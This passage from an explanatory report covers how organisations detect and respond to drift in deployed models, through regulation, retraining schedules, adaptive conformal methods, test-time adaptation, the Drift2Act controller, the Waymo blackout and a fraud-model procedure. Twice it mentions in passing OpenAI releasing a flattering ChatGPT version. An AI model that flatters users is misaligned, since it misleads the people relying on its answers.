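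This works only while the test remains meaningful. A threshold tested on patients with bacterial sepsis may behave differently on patients with a new virus, and a regulator could not tell that from a plan that permits a threshold change. The more general the planned response, the less a regulator can learn about it in advance. If the plan permitted "any change that improves performance", the FDA would in effect be letting the company decide.

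In an emergency, an organization can usually stop using a model without waiting for approval, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis alerts. Like a trading halt, this gives it time to find the cause of the problem. But patients and borrowers may depend on the service, so the organization will still have to choose a replacement.

### When changing nothing is the easiest choice

A less obvious weakness of rules for modifications is that they don't require a review when borrowers change but the loan model stays the same, even though the model may now be making far more mistakes. An improved version would need tests and documentation, while the outdated one can keep running until somebody acts on the monitoring results.

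The AI Act adds to this incentive because a system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use are an exception. A lender that introduces a loan model in 2027 and doesn't change its design can avoid the new duties, including monitoring. If it redesigns the model in 2028 because the economy has changed, it has to meet them all. Some lenders will redesign anyway, since bad loans cost money, but others may keep using the old model with overlays for longer than they should.

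A compulsory review date would reduce this problem because the company would have to justify keeping a model as well as changing it. SR 11-7 had one in its yearly review. Such reviews could also waste work on models that were still performing well, which is a reasonable argument for SR 26-2's flexible timing if banks really do monitor their models. But under SR 26-2, a bank that monitors poorly has fewer fixed occasions to discover that it does.

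### How much to leave to the company

Prior approval requires a company to choose its tests before it knows the results or has a commercial reason to ignore them. OpenAI released its flattering model despite some testers' doubts, and Zillow kept buying homes after its returns passed the limit it had set. An outside reviewer might have asked either company what would happen. Patients and borrowers also can't inspect the models that affect them, so they depend on someone else to do it.

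Critics of the American banking approach want more of this outside control. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker's *BankThink* section, objects that the agencies have left bankers to settle many of the problems of agentic AI by themselves. In September, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). In October, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

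One argument for giving banks discretion is that a bank sees its own customers and losses every day, whereas an outside reviewer has to learn about them from the bank, and the old model keeps making mistakes in the meantime. A detailed rule also tends to suit the systems that existed when officials wrote it. If the agencies had set a yearly testing schedule for AI agents in April 2026, it might have been far too slow for a supplier that changes its model every month. A single approved procedure could also lead many banks to react to a shock in the same way, as hedge funds did in August 2007.

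These arguments are stronger for some models than for others. A mistaken card-fraud alert often becomes clear within a day, and a bank can quickly restore the old model. Letting the bank act first is reasonable for a fraud model, as long as the bank also checks payments that raised no alert. A loan model's mistakes may take years to appear, and by then the bank cannot undo the loans. SR 26-2 calls for more rigorous oversight of models that matter more to the bank's business, but it does not give similar weight to how long their mistakes take to appear.

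## From an alarm to new operating rules

An organisation can update a model on a schedule, update it after an alarm, or let it adapt continuously. Production teams often use a fixed schedule or a fixed drift threshold, according to *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026). Under either policy, the old rules stay in force until the next update takes effect. Continuous adaptation can replace them sooner, but usually nobody checks each change before it reaches customers.

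### On a schedule or after an alarm

A schedule suits a model that gets worse gradually. The best schedule depends on what retraining costs, what mistakes cost and how the model will perform in future, as *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) points out. In the simplest case, each retraining costs C, and each day of the model's age adds an amount a to its daily losses. Retraining every P days then costs an average of C/P + aP/2 a day, which is lowest when

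P = √(2C/a)

If retraining and validating a model costs €50,000 and daily losses grow by €100 for each day since the last retraining, the best interval between retrainings is about 32 days. If the losses grow a quarter as fast, the interval doubles.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) found that alarms mostly did worse than scheduled updates when a long quiet period ended suddenly, across 3,933 simulated runs. Alarms should do better in this case, because scheduled updates achieve little while nothing changes. Each artificial stream had 10,000 examples, with a change starting halfway through. Each policy could retrain the model 5, 10 or 20 times and received every outcome immediately. The table shows average accuracy after the change for a model that stayed fixed between retrainings. In the last column, the old and new conditions alternated every 1,000 examples.

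| When the model retrains | Sudden change | Gradual change | Alternating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When the ADWIN detector raises an alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold did badly because it typically used up most of its retrainings before anything had changed. The policy retrained when the average error over the last 200 examples exceeded 27%, and the normal error rate was 23.8%. Chance alone gives such an average a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so it would exceed 27% about one time in seven. Dasari therefore compared the schedule with an alarm that went off too easily, and a well-tuned CUSUM chart might have done much better. ADWIN had the opposite fault and often missed gradual changes.

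With a sudden change, slow deployment unexpectedly raised the error-threshold policy's accuracy from 49.3% to 71.7%. The policy could not start a new retraining until the last one had finished, which left some of the budget for the real change. The same delay hurt the most frequent schedule, which called for a retraining every 500 examples when each took 520 to train and deploy. It had to skip every second retraining, so it ran only about 10 of the 20 planned. A bank that takes 28 days to deploy a model has the same problem if it plans an update every two weeks and can handle only one at a time.

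Two other studies had results more favorable to alarms. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, simulated the use of a model that predicts deaths in seven Toronto hospitals. During the pandemic, updates triggered by a shift in the inputs worked better than updates at fixed intervals of 7 to 60 days. The triggered version had more settings to tune, which may have helped it. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a model that forecasts computer capacity was retrained about half as often with a drift detector as on a monthly schedule. With the detector, it was usually about as accurate, but clearly worse on one machine's data.

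Unnecessary updates can also do harm. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025), a study of models that classify network traffic, advises against periodic retraining partly because a model can learn unstable features of the latest data. The study also found that these models lose significant precision within a week or two, so a team that doesn't retrain on a schedule needs a detector that catches changes quickly.

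Late outcomes delay scheduled retraining as well as alarms. If the bank learns outcomes after 60 days and retrains every 30, the first retraining that includes any outcomes from the new regime comes between day 60 and day 90 after the change. A CUSUM chart would take until about day 63 to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%. Retraining more often on outcomes from the old regime would not help.

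In Dasari's experiments, the choice of retraining policy hardly mattered when the model also learned from each outcome as it arrived. On the artificial data, such a model was 77.4% accurate without retraining and 77.1–77.2% accurate with it. But this was a simple linear model that received every outcome immediately, and Dasari did not test delayed outcomes.

### Adjusting after every outcome

A system can adjust how cautious its predictions are without changing the model itself. Suppose a trader wants a range for tomorrow's market volatility that contains the true value 90% of the time. The program looks at how large its past errors were and makes the range wide enough to have covered all but a share α_t of them. After each outcome, it updates that share:

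α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, 10%, err_t is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the steps. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) used γ = 0.005. Each miss then lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss, in line with the 10% target.

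The adjustment can be slow. Suppose a crisis raises the share of misses from 10% to 30%, and α_t would have to fall from 0.10 to 0.02 to bring it back to 10%. If the share of misses falls linearly with α_t, closing half the gap takes about 55 trading days (11 weeks). Making γ ten times larger cuts this to about five days, but three misses in a row would then push α_t below zero, where the method gives an infinitely wide range.

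Gibbs and Candès proved that, whatever the data do, the share of misses over T predictions differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT)

With their settings, this guarantees an error of at most one percentage point only after 18,100 trading days, or about 72 years. The method did far better in practice. They examined 12 stocks and presented four for which a fixed α had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in 2008. The adaptive version's share of misses, averaged over two years, stayed within the variation expected by chance.

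An average over years can still hide ranges that are too narrow in a crisis and too wide afterwards. For fraud, an overall target is also too easy to meet. A system that called every payment genuine would miss every fraud but be wrong on only 0.2% of payments, well within a 5% target. The bank would need separate targets for fraudulent and genuine payments.

The formula assumes that each outcome arrives before the next prediction. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, studied outcomes that arrive τ steps late, using

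α_{t+τ} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

This amounts to running τ separate sequences in rotation, each updated once every τ steps. With a delay of 60 trading days, closing half the gap in the crisis example would take 3,300 trading days, or 13 years. The range would adapt sooner if newer errors also replaced older ones in the sample that sets its width. Applying every late outcome to the latest α_t instead would speed up the updates. But *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes that late feedback can make such a controller overshoot, because it makes several predictions before it receives feedback on an update.

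El Halabi and Brandt suggest comparing the delay with how long past errors remain informative. A ten-day delay matters little if conditions persist for a year, but a lot if they last a week. The ratio of the two explained performance well in simulations where errors faded steadily, and less well where the data switched between hidden regimes. It doesn't apply to a single abrupt change, which has no typical duration to compare with the delay.

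### Adapting without outcomes

*Test-time adaptation* changes the model itself, using only the new inputs. One popular method, TENT, adjusts a small part of an image classifier after each batch to make its predictions more confident. It does this by lowering their average entropy, −Σ p(y) log p(y), which is highest when the model assigns every answer the same probability.

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested this on photographs with 15 kinds of distortion at five strengths. TENT raised average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. Rescaling the network's internal signals to suit each batch, without any learning, raised it by 12.2 points. With the strongest distortions, TENT raised accuracy from 56% to 81%. But each of the three methods tested made the model worse in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild changes,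 such as slight fog, which the original model already handled with at least 90% accuracy. A system that adapts continuously therefore risks becoming less accurate when its original model still works well.

The damage can also build up over time. Many methods use a "teacher" copy of the model, whose answers a "student" copy learns to match. The teacher then moves slightly towards the student after each batch:

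new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student

With β = 0.999, a common setting, the original model's weight in the teacher falls to 37% after 1,000 batches and to less than 1% after 5,000. The student's mistakes gradually become part of the teacher, which then produces training targets that reinforce them in the student.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the effect on distorted photographs. Without adaptation, the model was 18.0% accurate. One common adaptation method raised this to 27.3% over a standard test sequence, but when the sequence was repeated 20 times, average accuracy was only 7.9%. Freezing the teacher at its original weights gave 28.8% over one pass and 31.3% over 20. A teacher that updated more slowly was more accurate than the frozen one over 20 repetitions but much less accurate over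 100, so a test can be too short to reveal the problem. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse over 256 batches, though they tested different methods.

Another remedy is to reset the model to its original state from time to time. According to *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), existing methods often reset at the wrong moment and lose useful things the model has learned.

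None of this helps with a pure concept shift. If criminals learn to imitate ordinary payments, a method that rewards confident predictions may only increase the model's confidence that those payments are genuine.

### A controller that chooses the response

Because each response suits a different kind of change, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, built a system called Drift2Act that chooses among them. It works in five steps:

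1. It compares recent inputs with reference data and checks whether the model's confidence has changed. When outcomes are available, it also checks whether that confidence matches its accuracy.
2. It turns these signals into probabilities for four possibilities: no change, an input shift, a concept shift, or a change in one subgroup. The calculation resembles Hamilton's filter for recessions.
3. It requests the correct labels for a small random sample of recent cases, usually 8, 32 or 64 at a time.
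4. It calculates an upper bound on the current error rate from that sample.
5. It compares the bound with a limit of 20% and chooses a response.

Below the limit, the system chooses whichever option has the highest expected net benefit: doing nothing, recalibrating the model's probabilities, applying test-time adaptation or asking for more labels. Above the limit, it stops answering some or all cases, hands those cases to a person and schedules a rollback or retraining. A *cooldown* then prevents another rollback for 400 steps and another retraining for 800. It works like the accidental pauses in Dasari's experiment.

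The table shows the results on images of tissue from several hospitals, with labels arriving 50 steps after a request.

| Method | Steps above the error limit | Steps to recover | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Continuous adaptation | 3 | 74 | 58.0 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Handing over uncertain cases | 14 | 160 | 9.8 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
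| Drift2Act | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

Drift2Act also had the fewest steps above the limit on two other sets of images. But the numbers conflict with the paper's definitions. Recovery time counts the steps from the change until the error rate is back within the limit, so a recovery time of 62 steps should mean at least 62 steps above the limit, but the paper reports zero. The total costs also don't match the listed cost per step. Adapting costs 1 unit a step, so a total of 58 implies 58 steps of adapting, while the scheduled method retrains only every 1,200 steps. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Drift2Act beats the alternatives, though its design may still be sound.

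### Testing the guarantee

The upper bound is the share of errors in the sample plus a safety margin. For n labels at step t, the margin is

√(ln(π²n²/(6δ_t))/(2n)), with δ_t = 6δ/(π²t²)

where δ is the accepted risk, here 5%, that the bound ever fails. With 64 labels, the margin is already 31 percentage points at the first step and reaches 45 by step 1,000. Even if all 64 answers were correct, the bound would exceed the 20% limit. With these settings, the system should never leave its fallback mode. It would need about 180 labels without a single error to pass at the first step, and about 370 at step 1,000.

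The bank would need a far tighter bound. If its true error rate is 5% and it wants to prove that the rate is below 8%, this formula requires about 12,700 checked decisions, or 64 days at 200 a day. A bound that accounted for how rare errors are would require several times fewer checks.

Late labels cause a more basic problem. The main theorem bounds the error rate in the latest cases, but when labels arrive d steps late, the algorithm checks a window that ended d steps ago. The bound may hold for that window, but it doesn't cover the cases since. With outcomes 60 days late, the bank could pass the test every day for two months after an attack began. If it treated recent cases as unsafe until their outcomes arrived, it would always be in fallback mode.

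Lamaakal and colleagues tested delays of up to 100 steps. Raising the delay from 50 steps to 100 lengthened recovery from 62 to 78. They did not test anything like a loan book, where outcomes take years. Their guarantee is useful only where somebody can label a random sample quickly, as a bank can by telephoning cardholders.

The order of responses is also questionable. When the bound is too high, Drift2Act tries a rollback before retraining. That makes sense if a bad update caused the errors, as with the flattering version of ChatGPT. But if the world has changed, the earlier model is probably outdated too. In the paper's own estimates, retraining after a concept shift has a benefit of 1.05, compared with 0.60 for a rollback.

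### When the fallback fails

Handing cases to people works only if enough people are free. On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity. The robotaxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes a car asked for human confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the outage caused a sudden rise in these requests, which piled up, and the late replies added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

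Each confirmation request may have been reasonable on its own. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was new, and it believes they worked in smaller outages. The approach failed when many cars met dark signals at the same time. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves.

Independent reports support the main point of this account but describe the effects more bluntly. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that cars froze mid-ride and that videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights on. Waymo says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but it doesn't say how many cars got stuck, how many requests they sent or how long they waited. Without those numbers, outsiders can't calculate how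 often the fallback failed.

Afterwards Waymo changed the rule. It began sending all its cars an update with information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests, but it also removes some of the human checks that Waymo had once thought necessary. The company also promised to improve its emergency procedures.

Fewer requests may not be enough in a worse emergency. A commentary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who help one car at a time may then not be able to clear the jam, because the cars have to move in the right order. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that after a failure in a blackout, regulators should demand proof that Waymo can handle an earthquake (quoted in Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises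 Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)).

The fraud team could run into the same trouble. If investigators can handle 100 cases a day and a fallback rule sends them 500, 2,800 cases are waiting after a week, and the next customer waits four weeks for an answer. A fallback rule therefore needs a limit on how many cases it sends to investigators, and a second rule for what happens when they are busy.

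### A procedure for the fraud model

The bank can prepare most of its response before anything changes. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends that an organisation decide in advance which changes to allow, how to test them and which signals call for them. Change control plans for medical devices do the same. The procedure below uses the bank that checks 200 random decisions a day. Its limits and times are illustrative, and a real bank would need to set its own.

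Moving from an alarm to new operating rules starts with a written list of what the current rules assume. Each assumption gets a signal that would show it was wrong, and one person who has to act on that signal.

| Assumption | Signal | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% of the model's decisions are wrong | Random daily checks | Head of the fraud model |
| A correctly authenticated payment is probably genuine | Share of confirmed frauds in which criminals deceived the customer | Head of investigations |
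| People, not AI agents, make nearly all payments | Share of payments from known agents | Head of card payments |
| Investigators can finish each day's cases | Number of cases waiting at closing time | Operations manager |
| The rules follow current law | Calendar of dates on which laws change | Legal department |

To learn outcomes sooner, the bank phones the customers behind the 200 randomly chosen decisions each day, in addition to calling about the riskiest payments, instead of waiting 60 days for disputes. Because fraud is rare, the bank should draw more of the sample from payments that scored just below the alert level, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It should also keep a second chart that tracks disputes, because a customer deceived by a criminal may insist on the phone that the payment was genuine.

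**Alarm levels.** The CUSUM chart tuned for a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8% has an alarm threshold of 6.4. At half that level, the owner gets a warning and reviews recent cases, but changes nothing. This warning comes about a day and a half after errors rise, and a false one comes about every 18 days. The chart reaches the full threshold after 3.4 days on average, and the owner then has one day to turn on a temporary rule. A separate chart detects a jump to 20% in about 60 checks and turns the rule on automatically, because waiting for an explanation would do too much harm.

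An alarm from an input monitor only leads to more random checks.

In quiet times, the bank writes and validates a few temporary rules for likely attacks. One might delay large first transfers to a new recipient by 24 hours. The bank tests how many genuine payments the rule would delay and limits how many payments go to investigators. Once that limit is reached, the bank automatically asks the customer to confirm the payment and cancels it if they don't confirm within a day.

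The rule expires after 45 days unless its owner renews it with new evidence. Without an expiry date, an emergency measure can stay in force after it is outdated. Criminals will also learn to get around the rule.

**Testing the permanent rule.** The temporary rule gives the bank time to retrain the model and complete its usual 28 days of validation and deployment work. In the first ten days, the random checks supply 2,000 new outcomes. The bank sets some of these aside to test the new model, and also tests it on the past year's payments. A poor result on the older data need not stop the release, because the correct answers may have changed, but it is a reason to keep the old model ready in case the earlier regime returns.

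The bank releases the new model in stages. In the first week, the model handles 10% of payments, and the bank takes half its daily checks from that group, which gives 700 checks over the week. In 700 checks, a model with a 5% error rate makes about 35 mistakes, and one with an 8% rate makes about 56. If the bank withdraws the new model at 46 or more mistakes, it rejects a good model about 4% of the time and keeps a bad one about 7% of the time. If the bank keeps the model, it handles half of all payments in the second week and all of them after that.

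The bank also withdraws the new model if the queue of cases exceeds one day's work. It then returns to the old model together with the temporary rule, because using the old model alone caused the alarm.

### Where the days go

The table compares this procedure with that of a bank that waits for disputes and has nothing prepared. The five days for finding the cause and deciding are an assumption. The other figures in the middle column come from earlier examples.

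| Step | Nothing prepared | With the procedure | Days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes arrive | 60 days | 1 day | 59 |
| The evidence stands out from chance | 3.4 days | 3.4 days | 0 |
| Someone finds the cause and decides | 5 days | 1 day | 4 |
| A new rule takes effect | 28 days | Same day | 28 |
| Total | 96 days | 5 days | 91 |

The permanent model reaches all customers on about day 47, after a two-week staged release. Until then, the temporary rule limits the damage but won't stop every fraud.

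Getting outcomes sooner saves the most time, about twice as much as having a temporary rule ready. Doubling the number of checks would save only another day and a half. If the bank can't make 200 calls a day, a random sample of 50 a day would still raise the alarm after about 15 days instead of 63.

The order depends on the problem. If a bank already learns most outcomes within a day, the temporary rule saves the most. For a new law with a published date, the bank can start the 28 days of validation early and store both versions of the rule with their dates, as date-filtered systems do with statutes. A staged release won't work for a new law, because it applies to every customer from the first day.

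A loan model is the hardest case, because the bank can't check today whether somebody will repay in two years. It can watch for missed first payments, but these identify only some of the loans that will fail. Its best protection may be a temporary limit on new lending to groups whose circumstances have changed, such as restaurants in a pandemic. The bank will then turn away some applicants who would have repaid, so the limit needs an expiry date too.
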